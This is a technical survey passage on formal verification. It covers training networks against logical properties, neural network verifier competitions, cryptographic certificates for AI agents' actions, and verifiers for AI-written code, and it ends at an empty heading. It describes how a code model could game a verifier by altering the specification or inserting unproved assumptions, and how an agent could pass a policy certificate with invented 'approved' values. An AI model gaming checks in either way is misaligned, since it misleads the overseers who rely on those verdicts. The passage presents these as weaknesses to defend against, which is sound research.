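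Vehicle can't compile some properties into queries. Network verifiers can't handle a property that mixes "there is" with "for all", such as "there is a limit that the output never exceeds, whatever the input". Daggitt and colleagues used Marabou, which accepts only linear conditions, so Vehicle would reject the stopping-distance rule for highway driving and identify which part of the specification caused the problem. Vehicle also can't be used for much of computer vision and language processing, because nobody can state precisely what a correct answer is.

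### From the property to a loss

A loss is a number that training tries to reduce. A differentiable logic is a set of rules for turning a formula into a loss. Vehicle supports several, including DL2, which Fischer and colleagues introduced in 2019. In DL2, "x ≤ y" becomes max(0, x − y), and "and" becomes addition. If we write v for c + 2s − r and ignore the difference between < and ≤, the car's property becomes

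loss = max(0, −1.25 − v) + max(0, v − 1.25)

When s = 1 and r = 0.5, v = c + 1.5. If the network outputs −1, then v = 0.5 and the loss is 0, which means the property holds for these readings. If it outputs 0.5, then v = 2 and the loss is 0.75, the amount by which v exceeds the limit. Lowering this output by 0.1 lowers the loss by 0.1, so training pushes the output toward satisfying the property.

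Vehicle passes the condition on s and r to the training program as the region to sample from, rather than including it in the formula.

Daggitt and colleagues proved in Agda that the translations into losses and queries are sound, and that the two outputs are logically equivalent in a general sense. They have not formally proved that the export to Agda is correct.

### Why a low loss is not a proof

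The equivalence concerns the formula, but training evaluates the loss only on samples and can miss a violation. Suppose a network outputs exactly r − 2s, which makes v zero, except in a square of readings 0.01 metres wide, where its output is too high by 2, which makes the property false. The square covers about one part in 420,000 of the permitted readings, so the average loss is less than two millionths, and 10,000 random samples have about a 98% chance of missing the square.

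Searching for bad inputs works better than random sampling, but it can still miss them. A projected gradient descent attack starts near a known input and repeatedly moves in the direction that increases the loss. Flinkow and colleagues used DL2 to train classifiers of handwritten digits to keep the correct label's score above a threshold. The attack found no violations on the test images. Marabou proved the property for only 24% of the images it examined, ran out of time on 29%, and found counterexamples for the rest.

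DL2 itself contributes to this problem. Once an input satisfies the property, its loss is 0 and stays 0 under small changes, so the search has no direction to follow towards a nearby violation.

### Adequate losses

In *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic*, Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026) call a translation adequate if a low loss guarantees that the network satisfies the specification and a network that satisfies it has a correspondingly low loss. Fischer and colleagues proved only that the DL2 loss is 0 if and only if the specification holds. Capucci and colleagues object that training almost never reaches exactly 0. The theorem gives no meaning to the difference between a loss of 0.001 and a loss of 0.75, so it doesn't explain why reducing the loss should help.

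Older many-valued logics have a different weakness. In Gödel logic, the truth value of "A and B" is the lower of the two truth values, so training gets no gradient from the higher one.

Varnai and Dimarogonas showed in 2020 that the "and" of a differentiable logic, an operation on numbers written ∘ here, cannot have three desirable properties at once: repeating a statement changes nothing (a ∘ a = a), grouping doesn't matter, and any improvement in either part improves the whole. The first two give a ∘ (a ∘ b) = (a ∘ a) ∘ b = a ∘ b. By the third property, different inputs on the right must give different results, so a ∘ b = b. The same argument on the left gives a ∘ b = a, so a and b would always have to be equal.

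DL2 gives up the rule about repetition, since stating a requirement twice doubles its loss. It also lacks a proper negation and implication. Varnai and Dimarogonas's own logic gives up the rule about grouping. Quantitative linear logic gives up the rule about repetition, but in a way that people can control. It translates "x ≤ y" into x − y, without cutting off negative values, and combines losses a and b as follows:

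- "A and B" becomes (1/p) ln(eᵖᵃ + eᵖᵇ).
- "A or B" becomes −(1/p) ln(e⁻ᵖᵃ + e⁻ᵖᵇ).

A larger p makes the logic harder, meaning that the loss for "and" gets closer to the larger of the two losses and the loss for "or" gets closer to the smaller. Stating a requirement twice adds only (ln 2)/p to its loss. For the car with p = 5, the satisfied case now has a loss of −0.749 instead of 0, and the violated case still has a loss of about 0.75. The loss therefore also measures the margin by which an input satisfies the property, so a search can look for a violation by increasing the loss.

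The logic restores negation, implication, most of the usual laws and useful gradients. Capucci and colleagues also define a proof system in which each proof has a numerical score, and prove that whenever the loss at an input is ℓ, the best proof of the specification at that input scores e^(−ℓ). The two cases for the car score 2.11 and 0.47.

The adequacy theorem uses a graded notion of truth, which matches ordinary truth only in the limit of large p. Suppose a specification requires A or B, and the network violates each by 0.01. With p = 5, the loss is about −0.13, which looks like success even though A and B are both false. The theorem also covers only one input at a time, so it doesn't apply to claims about every input in a continuous range, which are what make verification hard. Flinkow and colleagues prove no bound that would let anyone infer from a test loss that the specification holds.

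Their experiments do suggest that the logic helps. The table gives results, averaged over five training runs, for digit classifiers trained to keep the correct label's score highest when each pixel changes by up to 0.2. Each Marabou query had a 30-second time limit.

| Logic used in training | Accuracy | Withstood the attack | Verified | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DL2 | 97.1% | 70.4% | 10.4% | 26.4% |
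| Gödel | 97.5% | 94.7% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Varnai and Dimarogonas | 97.7% | 68.5% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| Quantitative linear logic | 96.1% | 67.7% | 46.0% | 30.0% |

The Gödel networks withstood the most attacks, but Marabou found counterexamples for nearly every image. Quantitative linear logic did best on verification, but its results had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points between runs. On a dice-face recognition task, it reached only 14.7%, against 10.6% for the next-best logic.

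### How a verifier answers a query

Most of these networks consist of weighted sums and ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with 0. A complete verifier, which settles every query given enough time, combines bounds with case splitting. One example network has an input x between −1 and 1, two hidden units ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and an output y that is their sum. The query is whether y can exceed 1.5.

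Each unit lies between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2, which doesn't settle the query. The verifier therefore splits the query into two cases. If x is at least 0, the second unit is 0 and the first is at most 1. If x is negative, the first unit is 0 and the second is at most 1. In both cases y is at most 1, so it can't exceed 1.5 and the query has no solution.

Better bounds can make the split unnecessary. On this range, ReLU(x) is at most (1 + x)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding these gives y ≤ 1, because the x terms cancel. Larger networks usually need both splitting and better bounds. Once the verifier has fixed the case for every ReLU, the network is a linear function, and standard methods can decide the query exactly. But 300 ReLUs can have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, so the verifier needs bounds that rule out large groups of them together.

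### Scale and disagreements

The annual competition VNN-COMP has compared neural network verifiers since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 tools, 553 networks and 3,618 problems. α,β-CROWN, which computes linear bounds on graphics processors and splits cases where necessary, won in both years. In the main track of 2026, it settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182.

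The largest network was an image classifier with 138 million weights, but the problems posed for it concerned changes to the pixels of particular images. The vision transformers, which have the same basic design as language models, had two or three layers and about 70,000 weights, and each pixel could change by only 1/255 of its range. In a separate test on 60,000 problems from networks trained to be provably robust, α,β-CROWN failed to settle 2,994 within 1,000 seconds each.

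One set of problems concerned text, including questions about whether a chatbot is human. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network classifies the list. The verifier checks every point in a box around a sentence's known paraphrases. A new paraphrase may fall outside the box, so the embedding gap remains.

The organisers usually don't know the right answers. When tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply a counterexample, which the organisers test by running the network. They award 10 points for a correct answer and deduct 150 for an incorrect one. In the 2026 main track, Ladner and colleagues counted 1,135 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. Agate, a new tool with a bug in the code that writes out counterexamples, had 955 of them, NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum had 58 and α,β-CROWN had one.

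A false proof can go unnoticed if no tool finds a counterexample. To address this, one set of problems has hidden counterexamples that standard searches tend to miss, and another encodes logic puzzles with known answers. Such tests matter for the runner-up, Vibecheck, which settled only 56 fewer problems than the winner. Its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. The competition recorded no incorrect answers from Vibecheck but didn't require checkable proofs, so confidence in its 1,947 "no counterexample" verdicts depends on comparison with other tools.

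### Rounding and checkable proofs

Vehicle, like VerSAILLE and many verifiers, ignores rounding. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Two programs that add the same terms in different orders can therefore get different outputs from the same network, and a proof about exact numbers may not hold for either program. Rounding can also affect the verifier's own bounds and make an unsafe network look safe. Some tools, such as PyRAT when it runs on a CPU, guard against this by allowing for rounding.

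Rounding makes even counterexamples hard to judge. Earlier rounds of the competition accepted inputs that slightly broke the stated limits, so in principle one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for a counterexample to a slightly different one. Since 2026, the input has to meet the limits exactly, and the organisers compute the output with a fixed version of a standard program. If the output misses the required condition by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result doesn't count against tools that reported a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the verdict in these borderline cases still depends on the software that runs the network.

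Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network, but checking that none exists requires a certificate. Isac, Barrett, Zhang and Katz published a method in 2022 that lets Marabou produce one. The certificate records how Marabou split the query into cases and which conditions to combine in each case to reach a contradiction. In the small network above, the case x ≥ 0 has the conditions y = x, x ≤ 1 and y > 1.5. Combining the first two gives y ≤ 1, which contradicts the third. A checker needs only simple arithmetic to confirm this, and it can do that arithmetic in exact fractions.

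Such proofs can be long, and *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2026) is about shortening them. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring proofs from every tool as a longer-term goal for the competition. Daggitt and colleagues are exploring whether certificates that Agda can check could replace Vehicle's stored verdicts. Users would then no longer have to trust the network verifier, but they would still have to trust the software that runs the network, because a certificate about exact numbers doesn't cover that software's rounding.

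## Policies compiled into polynomial certificates

Marabou's certificates can grow long because they record every case. Cryptographers can make a certificate short, however long the evidence behind it, once the claim is written as polynomial equations. Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes such certificates for the actions of AI agents, by analogy with proof-carrying code, which comes with a formal proof that it is safe to run. A compiler takes a policy written in first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "or", "not", "for every" and "there is", and turns it into polynomial constraints. The agent must attach to its action a short proof that the constraints hold, and the receiving system carries out the action only if the proof passes its check.

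Unlike a monitor, the receiver needs no record of what the agent did, and the agent can keep its evidence private.

### From a policy to a number

The translation assigns each formula a number, which is 0 if the formula is true and positive if it is false. The rules are:

| Formula | Value |
|---|---|
| s = t | (s − t)² |
| A and B | value of A + value of B |
| A or B | value of A × value of B |
| A holds for every line of a table | sum of A's values over the lines |
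| every entry in a column is below a limit | 0 if so, 1 if not |

*Arithmetisation of computation via polynomial semantics for first-order logic* (Gabbay, 2024) sets out an earlier version, which also turns "there is" into a product over the lines. "Not" has no rule of its own, but Gabbay shows how to build it from the other rules by treating a formula's value as a number.

The policy "approved = 1 or amount = 0" allows a payment only with approval. It compiles to the polynomial (approved − 1)² × amount². For an unapproved payment of 50, the polynomial equals 1 × 2,500 = 2,500, which is nonzero, so the receiver refuses the payment. If approved is 1, the first factor is 0, and the payment passes whatever the amount.

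Gabbay's theorem is that the value is 0 exactly when the formula is true, so the translation is sound and complete. This holds because "or" becomes a product, which is 0 exactly when at least one of its factors is 0. "And" becomes a sum, and the squares keep its parts from being negative, so the sum is 0 only when both parts are 0. Without the squares, "approved = 1 and amount = 0" would have the value (approved − 1) + amount, and an unapproved payment of 1 would pass because −1 + 1 = 0.

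DL2, the logic that turns a property into a training loss, has nearly the same rules. Capucci and colleagues object that training almost never reaches exactly 0. That objection doesn't apply here, because the inputs are whole numbers and only an exact 0 counts.

### An answer with its evidence

Gabbay's main example is the power function, defined by a⁰ = 1 and aᵇ⁺¹ = a × aᵇ. To show that 2² = 4, the prover, which is the agent or a program working for it, supplies a table:

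| Line | Base | Exponent | Result | Pointer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The formula requires every pointer to be the number of a line in the table. Each line must also either have exponent 0 and result 1, or have the same base as the line it points to, an exponent one higher, and a result equal to that line's result multiplied by the base. Since the exponent falls by one at each pointer, the pointers can't form a cycle, and every chain must end at exponent 0.

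A table that contains only the line (2, 2, 4, 2) gives the right answer but fails because its pointer refers to a second line that doesn't exist. Gabbay uses this example to distinguish a validator that checks whether an action complies from one that checks whether the action carries evidence that it complies. The second kind can reject evidence over an irrelevant detail. For example, if the unused pointer in line 1 above were 0 instead of 1, the table would fail even though every result in it would still be correct and have a full derivation. But every true statement about powers has some table that passes, so the validator is complete in Namjoshi and Zuck's sense.

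A policy about an agent's history could work the same way. For the backup rule, each deletion in the log would include a pointer to an earlier backup of the same file.

### Interactive proofs and sum-check

So far the receiver would still have to read the whole table. Interactive proofs, which Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced in the 1980s, offer a way to avoid this. A verifier asks an untrusted prover random questions and accepts a small chance of error. The basic tool is the sum-check protocol, which MIT's *SumCheck* (2026) explains in detail. The protocol lets a verifier check the sum of a polynomial's values over a huge number of points. This suits Gabbay's translation, which expresses "for every" as a sum.

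Suppose a log has four payments, none of them approved, with amounts 0, 0, 0 and 3. Two bits, x and y, number the payments, and the last one has x = y = 1. The polynomial 3xy gives each payment's amount, and the policy's value is (0 − 1)² × (3xy)² = 9x²y². The policy's values over the four payments sum to 9, but a dishonest prover claims the sum is 0. All arithmetic is modulo 101, so only the remainder after division by 101 counts.

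1. The verifier asks for the sum over y alone, as a polynomial in x. The true answer is 9x², but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 9 and would expose the lie. The prover sends 9x² − 9x, whose values add up to 0.
2. The verifier draws a random x, say 5. The prover's polynomial gives 180 there, which is 79 modulo 101. The verifier now asks for the polynomial in y at x = 5, and its values at 0 and 1 must add up to 79. The true polynomial, 23y², doesn't fit, so the prover sends 23y² + 56y.
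3. The verifier draws a random y, say 2. The prover's polynomial gives 204, which is 2 modulo 101. The verifier works out 9x²y² for itself at this point and gets 900, which is 92 modulo 101. The two disagree, so it rejects the claim.

If the verifier had drawn x = 0 in step 2, the false polynomial would have agreed with the true one, and the prover could have passed the remaining checks by answering honestly. But two different polynomials of degree d agree on at most d points. With m variables and a modulus p, a false claim therefore survives with probability at most m·d/p.

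The verifier's questions all follow mechanically from the formula and the size of the log. The policy "approved = 1 or amount = 0" is a product of two squares, so its degree is at most 4 in each variable. A log of about a million payments needs 20 variables and therefore 20 rounds, in which the prover sends at most 100 numbers in total. With a 128-bit modulus p, the chance of error is at most 80/p, which is less than one in 10³⁶. By contrast, a check of 2,995 random payments would miss a single violation in a million-payment log about 99.7% of the time.

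Shamir's theorem, published in 1992 as *IP = PSPACE*, extends this method to formulas in which "for every" and "there is" alternate. In the usual presentation, 1 stands for true, "for every" becomes a product and "there is" becomes a sum. For example, the statement that for every bit x there is a bit y different from x uses the expression x(1 − y) + (1 − x)y, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 otherwise. Its sum over y is 1 for each x, and the product of these sums is 1, so the statement is true. The reversed statement, that some y differs from every x, gives 0. The verifier removes one quantifier per round as before, with an extra step to keep the polynomials' degrees low.

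The theorem covers every question that a computer can decide using memory polynomial in the question's length. One such question is whether all runs of a finite state machine satisfy an LTL formula. Another is whether a ReLU network has a counterexample to a linear query, since a program can try the combinations of cases one after another, reusing the same memory. For all of these questions, a verifier can run quickly without any assumptions about the prover.

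The difficulty is the prover's workload, which MIT's notes put at 2^(S log S) steps or more for a computation that uses S bits of memory. For just 100 bits, that is about 2⁶⁶⁴ steps. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum's 2008 GKR protocol, which is built only from sum-check, reduced the prover's work to a polynomial in the size of the computation. The verifier saves much time only if the computation is shallow, meaning it has no long chain of dependent steps.

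### From questions to a certificate

In step 3, the verifier needed the policy's value at a random point, and computing it would normally require reading the whole log. ZKProof (2020), a standards group for cryptographic proofs, notes that sum-check alone therefore doesn't give short proofs about long private evidence, and that there is strong evidence that no interactive proof can. Cryptographers add a commitment, a short string that fixes the prover's table in advance, so the prover can later reveal the table's value at one point but can't change the table. They also replace the verifier's random draws with a hash of the prover's messages, so the proof is a single file and requires no interaction.

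The result is a SNARK (succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge). *Prezta* (2026), which applies SNARKs to decisions about who may access a system, gives the standard definition. An honest prover's proof always passes. If a prover with limited computing power produces a proof that passes, then, except with negligible probability, it must have evidence that satisfies the constraints. The proof must also grow more slowly than the evidence. Proofs this short require the limit on the prover's computing power, whereas Shamir's guarantee holds against any prover.

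In Gabbay's design, the certificate lists the policy and compiler version, the action, the public data, and the approved verifier key and settings, followed by the proof. The proof shows that there is private data for which the compiled policy evaluates to 0.

Most SNARKs calculate modulo a prime, as in the sum-check example, and Gabbay's theorem can fail in that arithmetic. Modulo 101, an unapproved payment of 10 satisfies "approved = 1 and amount = 0", because 1 + 100 = 101, which counts as 0. A large prime helps only if the values stay small. If a million payments are each below a billion, the policy's values add up to at most about 10²⁴, far below a 128-bit prime. But a dishonest prover can choose very large private numbers unless the constraints also limit their size. Gabbay's 2024 scheme uses a prime near 2²⁵⁶, on the grounds that a prover's memory limits how large its numbers can be.

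Zinc, a proof system (IACR, 2025), avoids the problem by proving statements about whole numbers and fractions directly. This makes it a natural target for Gabbay's translation. But Shirzad, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) say Zinc's commitments are not fully succinct, and they present a replacement whose proofs grow only with the logarithm of the data's size.

Unlike the translation, the 2024 scheme for short proofs handles only formulas with a single "for every" at the front. Gabbay suspects that this is enough for any policy but hasn't proved it. The tables are also finite, so a certificate can show that an agent answered every request in a log, but not that it will answer every future request.

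### What a valid certificate depends on

The theorem covers the rules as written, but a compiler can still apply them wrongly. For example, it might omit the check that pointers stay within the table. Gabbay represents each column by the polynomial that passes through its entries, which also has values outside the table. A prover could then submit the lines (2, 2, 0, 0) and (2, 3, 0, 1). The second line follows correctly from the first. The first points to line 0, which doesn't exist, but the polynomials give base 2, exponent 1 and result 0 there, so the first line seems to follow too, and the receiver would accept a valid cryptographic proof that 2² = 0.

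Such missing constraints are a known problem in practice, and *ConsCS* presents a tool that looks for them in programs written in Circom, a popular language for writing constraints. Researchers have begun to verify the translation step. *Bounded verification for finite-field-blasting in a compiler for zero knowledge proofs* (2025) covers part of one compiler pass. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) goes further for S-two, a system that proves that a program ran correctly. It uses the proof assistant Lean to prove that if any tables satisfy S-two's constraints, the program has a valid run with the agreed start and end. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) proves that a model of the verifier accepts exactly the valid changes to one kind of authenticated database. These results show that such proofs are feasible, but none covers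 a compiler for Gabbay's logic.

A more basic weakness is that the certificate doesn't establish the facts the policy depends on. If "approved" is part of the private data, the certificate shows only that some value of "approved" satisfies the policy. The value 1 always does, so an agent could certify any payment. The receiver therefore has to supply the value, or the policy has to require the approver's digital signature. Even a signature shows only who made a statement, and the statement may be false. An agent could also send the same payment and certificate twice unless the public data includes something like a serial number.

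The main unknown is how much computation the certificates require. Gabbay gives no proving times and lists benchmarks as future work. For "approved = 1 or amount = 0", a receiver that has the two numbers can do the calculation itself, so a certificate is worthwhile only if the evidence is long or confidential. The amount of computation also depends on how the policy is written. A table for 2¹⁰⁰⁰ has 1,001 lines under the definition above, but only 11 if each step halves the exponent. In the 2024 paper's analysis, "and" adds nothing to the degree of the polynomials, "or" adds the degrees of its parts, and following a pointer multiplies them.

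The implementation is at an early stage. Gabbay reports unpublished work that translates the logic into constraints for Zinc, and a study of how to do the same for Halo2, an established SNARK system. Andrew Mendelsohn presented his joint design with Gabbay, "SNARKs for First Order Logic", at a workshop in Rome in May 2026, and they have submitted a conference paper. Anyone who wants certificates sooner can write the policy check as an ordinary program and run it in a system such as Cairo, RISC Zero or Jolt, which already produce short proofs that a program ran correctly. But someone would then have to show that the program matches the policy, a step Gabbay's compiler is meant to remove.

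The compiler can't correct a badly written policy. For example, the policy "approved = 1 or amount = 0" doesn't restrict the recipient, so an agent with approval to pay one supplier could pay another and attach a valid certificate.

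## Program verifiers for AI-written code, and who checks the verifier

A program verifier tries to prove that a program does what its specification requires on every input, before anyone runs it. The specification is usually a contract. Its precondition states what the program may assume about the input, and its postcondition states what must be true when the program finishes. The verifier turns the program and the contract into proof obligations, which are formulas that together imply that the program satisfies the contract. An automatic prover such as Z3 then tries to prove each one. Dafny, Verus (for Rust) and Nagini (for Python) all work this way.

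### From a contract to proof obligations

Edsger Dijkstra published the standard method in 1975. It works backwards from the postcondition. The weakest precondition of a program S for a condition Q, written wp(S, Q), is true before S runs in exactly those cases where S will finish with Q true. Three rules cover programs without loops:

- Assignment: wp(x := e, Q) is Q with e in place of x.
- Sequence: wp(S; T, Q) = wp(S, wp(T, Q)).
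- Branching: wp(if B then S else T, Q) = (B → wp(S, Q)) ∧ (¬B → wp(T, Q)).

Take a program that returns the larger of two numbers a and b:

m := a; if b > m then m := b

It has no precondition. Its postcondition Q is m ≥ a ∧ m ≥ b ∧ (m = a ∨ m = b). The verifier starts at the end:

1. For the assignment m := b, it puts b in place of m in Q. The result simplifies to b ≥ a.
2. For the branch, it gets (b > m → b ≥ a) ∧ (b ≤ m → Q), since the program does nothing if b ≤ m.
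3. For the first assignment, it puts a in place of m. This gives (b > a → b ≥ a) ∧ (b ≤ a → a ≥ a ∧ a ≥ b ∧ (a = a ∨ a = b)).

Both halves are true for all numbers, so the program is correct. If the programmer had typed b < m instead of b > m, the first half would have been b < a → b ≥ a. The prover would have refuted it with, say, a = 2 and b = 1, for which the faulty program returns 1.

A program satisfies its contract if and only if its precondition implies the weakest precondition for its postcondition. If the program has no loops, deriving this implication takes only substitution and requires no choices.

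### What a loop needs

Substitution doesn't work for a loop, because the number of passes isn't known in advance. The verifier needs an invariant, from which it derives three obligations: the invariant is true when the loop starts, each pass preserves it, and it implies the postcondition when the loop ends. Proving that the loop ends requires another obligation, usually that some whole number falls with every pass and can't go below zero.

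*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that looks for x in an array and returns a position i. The contract has three clauses: i lies between 0 and the array's length, the entry at i is x unless i equals the length, and no earlier entry is x. The first and third clauses also serve as the invariant. The second can't, because it is false at the start whenever the first entry isn't x, so even in this example somebody has to pick the right clauses.

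Usually the contract helps less. In *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier*, Feng, Kurin and colleagues (2026) verify a program that decides whether a number n is not prime. The contract defines a prime as a number above 1 with exactly two divisors. The program tries i = 2, 3, 4 and so on while i² ≤ n, and sets the variable ret to true if i divides n. The invariant is that ret is false exactly when no number from 2 to i − 1 divides n, and that (i − 1)² ≤ n. The contract doesn't mention i, ret or squares. The verifier, Velvet, derived 15 proof obligations from the program and its invariant. Software proved 14 of them automatically. The last, the fact from number theory that makes it safe to stop at the square root, needed a separate proof.

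No algorithm can find a provable invariant for every correct program, by the same argument that rules out an algorithm for reliable test sets. But a person or a language model can still propose invariants, and Meyer (2025), in *AI for software engineering*, considers this a promising use of AI because many people find the task daunting. Nobody has to trust a proposed invariant, because a wrong one fails a proof obligation and at worst leaves a correct program unproved.

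### Training a model against a verifier

Most systems that combine language models with verifiers use the verifier only to filter or repair finished answers. Ma's team at UC Berkeley and AWS made it part of reinforcement learning. In their annotation repair task, the model receives a correct program and its specification and has to supply the invariants and other hints that the verifier needs. In their code generation task, it receives only the specification and has to write the program as well. It has up to 20 turns, in which it can run the verifier, read which obligations failed, run its program and submit an answer.

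A model rewarded only when the verifier accepts its submission learns nothing if all its attempts fail. Ma and colleagues therefore count the obligations of each kind before the episode starts and reward the share that the submission meets, giving more weight to the kinds that matter most for the task. Suppose a code-generation task has three postconditions with a total weight of 1 and two array-bounds obligations with a total weight of 0.5. A submission that fails only one postcondition scores (2/3 + 0.5)/1.5, or about 0.78. Because the counts are fixed, a model can't raise its score by adding an easy invariant such as "true".

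It could still cheat by changing the question. If it deletes m ≥ b from the contract for the larger of two numbers, a program that always returns a passes. The training software therefore extracts the specification from each submission and requires an exact match with the original, so it catches added and strengthened clauses as well as weakened ones. A second check looks for constructs that tell the verifier to accept something without proof, such as unchecked assumptions. These checks outrank the verifier in the final score:

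| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Fully verified, specification unchanged | 2 to 3 |
| Honest partial proof | 0 to 1 |
| Verified, but with an altered specification | −1 to 0 |
| Nothing submitted | −1.5 |
| Contains an unproved assumption | −2 or lower |

The next table gives the share of programs outside the training set that a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model verified. DafnyBench consists of textbook-style programs, and SWE-Proof consists of formal models of real changes to Python projects. HumanEval-Verus uses a language and a verifier that were not part of this training.

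| Benchmark and task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench, code generation | 66.1% | 93.5% |
| DafnyBench, annotation repair | 67.4% | 76.7% |
| SWE-Proof, code generation | 56.3% | 100% |
| SWE-Proof, annotation repair | 3.1% | 68.8% |
| HumanEval-Verus, code generation | 17.2% | 36.6% |

When rewarded only for acceptance, with all other settings unchanged, the model scored 71.0% on DafnyBench code generation, so the partial credit accounts for most of the gain. Training it to imitate finished proofs lowered its score to 53.2%. Part of the gain comes from a second model, trained only to repair annotations, which can finish proofs that the first model leaves incomplete. Without the second model, the DafnyBench score is 88.7%.

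The final figures somewhat overstate the models' performance, because the team reported whichever version of each model did best on the test programs. The SWE-Proof percentages are all multiples of 1/32, so the perfect score may rest on only a few dozen programs. Claude Opus 4.7 was not far ahead of the small trained model on DafnyBench code generation, where it verified 97.6%. The small model was still weak at writing proofs, and on annotation repair it managed 76.7% against Claude's 95.4%.

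SWE-Proof also shows why a validator must check what people deploy. In one experiment, the model had to submit a patch for the real project together with a verified formal model of the intended behaviour. The verifier checked only the formal model, while the project's hidden tests checked the patch. Before training, 76.1% of the formal models verified but only 59.6% of the patches passed. Training raised the best figures to 88.1% and 72.5%, so learning to prove seems to have helped with the patches, but they still needed testing because a formal model could verify even when the patch was wrong.

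### Accepted but too weak

In that study the specification was fixed. When a language model writes the contract too, acceptance shows only that the program satisfies the contract. For example, with the contract m ≥ a ∧ m ≥ b, a verifier would accept a program that returns |a| + |b| as the larger of a and b.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VerusEval*, measured how often this kind of thing happens. They had five language models write contracts and proofs for 762 Rust tasks, each of which came with its code, and compared each contract with a reference contract for the same task. If the reference has precondition P₀ and postcondition Q₀, and the generated contract has P and Q, they asked Verus to prove four implications:

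- P₀ → P and Q → Q₀. If both hold, the generated contract is sound: it covers every input that the reference covers and allows no output that the reference forbids.
- P → P₀ and Q₀ → Q. If both hold, it is complete: it demands nothing beyond the reference.

The weak contract for the larger of two numbers is complete, but for a = 1 and b = 2 it allows the output 3, so Q → Q₀ fails and the contract is unsound.

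Verus accepted 7,081 of the submissions that could be compared, but only 42.3% of these passed all three of the study's checks: comparison with the reference, concrete inputs and outputs, and a test for trivially true contracts. For about a quarter of the accepted submissions, Verus could not prove that the generated postcondition implies the reference postcondition (Q → Q₀), which suggests that the generated one is too weak. Verus rejected the reverse implication more often, because generated postconditions often seemed stronger than the reference. In both cases, a rejection means only that a proof attempt failed. Concrete counterexamples or proofs of triviality support 44.7% of all the flags, or about 24% of accepted submissions.

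Acceptance rates also ranked systems poorly. Using GPT-4o, AutoVerus got 77.0% of its submissions accepted and StarVerus got 73.4%. But Verus could prove that 12.6% of AutoVerus's postconditions were true of any output, compared with 0.4% of StarVerus's. The strongest models of late 2026 probably write better contracts than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, but acceptance is a weak measure whichever model is used.

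Testing the contracts on examples catches fewer errors than comparing them with the reference. Of the contracts that passed every example, Verus could prove only 63.2% equivalent to the reference. The reference can also be wrong. For a task about the smallest number in an array, it omitted the requirement that the answer be in the array. All 11 accepted submissions included it, so the comparison flagged them all until Wang and colleagues repaired the reference.

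Feng and colleagues instead use random testing in LeetProof, a system that turns a task description into a proved program. For each test input with a known answer, the software checks that the contract permits the input and accepts the answer. It then searches for any other output that the contract also accepts, trying random values and small changes to the right answer. One draft contract for recognising a rotated sorted array read "if the result is true, the array has the property". The search immediately found that "false" satisfied this contract for every array, so a program that always returned "false" would have passed.

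This search and some follow-up with an AI prover found 34 faulty entries out of 350 in the reference contracts of two published benchmarks, VERINA and CLEVER. In 28 of them the postcondition was too weak. The researchers judged their own generated contracts by having the prover try to show that the preconditions were equivalent to VERINA's, and that the postconditions were equivalent wherever the precondition held. It proved 150 of 188 contracts equivalent, and after examining the rest by hand, the researchers counted five as real errors. The random search is much faster, finding 13 of VERINA's faults in 9 minutes, while the equivalence proofs took about eight hours. But it works only if each input has one right answer, and it missed all three plainly wrong contracts because they excluded correct answers in unusual cases that the tests didn't include. (The researchers use "sound" and "complete"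 the opposite way round from *VerusEval*.)

A proof can also succeed when the specification omits a requirement. Farchi (2026), in *Trust the Spec, Not the Code*, had a language model write formal contracts for bank transfers, and proved that no transfer changes the total amount of money. The first version didn't require the paying account to belong to the person named as paying. The proof was correct with or without that requirement, and Farchi noticed the omission only on reading the contract.

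### Small kernels and proof-carrying code

Every verdict so far depends on the verifier, which is itself a program. Neural network verifiers have returned wrong answers in competition, and the provers behind Dafny and Verus are also large programs. Anyone who checks the verifier with another program has to trust that program, and so on.

Proof assistants such as Lean keep the last program in this chain, the kernel, small. Whatever finds a proof, whether a person, an automatic prover or a language model, must write it out as a proof term, a complete record of the steps. The kernel then checks each step against the rules of the logic. *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes the kernel as a program with the minimum machinery needed to construct expressions in Lean's logical language. *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes by Freer and Subramanian (2026), explains that this suits AI because only the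 kernel has to be trusted, so proof terms can come from an unreliable source.

In 1996, George Necula and Peter Lee applied the same division of labour to programs from untrusted suppliers, under the name proof-carrying code. The receiver publishes a safety policy, such as "read only from this block of memory", and the supplier sends machine code with a proof attached. The receiver's computer derives the obligations from the code it received, using rules like Dijkstra's, and a small checker confirms that the attached proof proves them. If someone tampers with the code on the way, the obligations usually change and the proof no longer proves them. If the proof still works, the altered code also satisfies the policy. Necula and Lee used this method for network packet filters, which an operating system could then run at full speed without checking them as they ran.

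The receiver still has to trust the program that derives the obligations. In 2001, Andrew Appel proposed removing that program from the trusted base by starting the proof from a definition of what each processor instruction does. Velvet does something similar at the level of a programming language. Lean checks a proof that a program meets its contract if Velvet's obligations hold, so a mistake in the derivation would go undetected only if Lean's kernel missed it.

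### Verified checkers and faulty kernels

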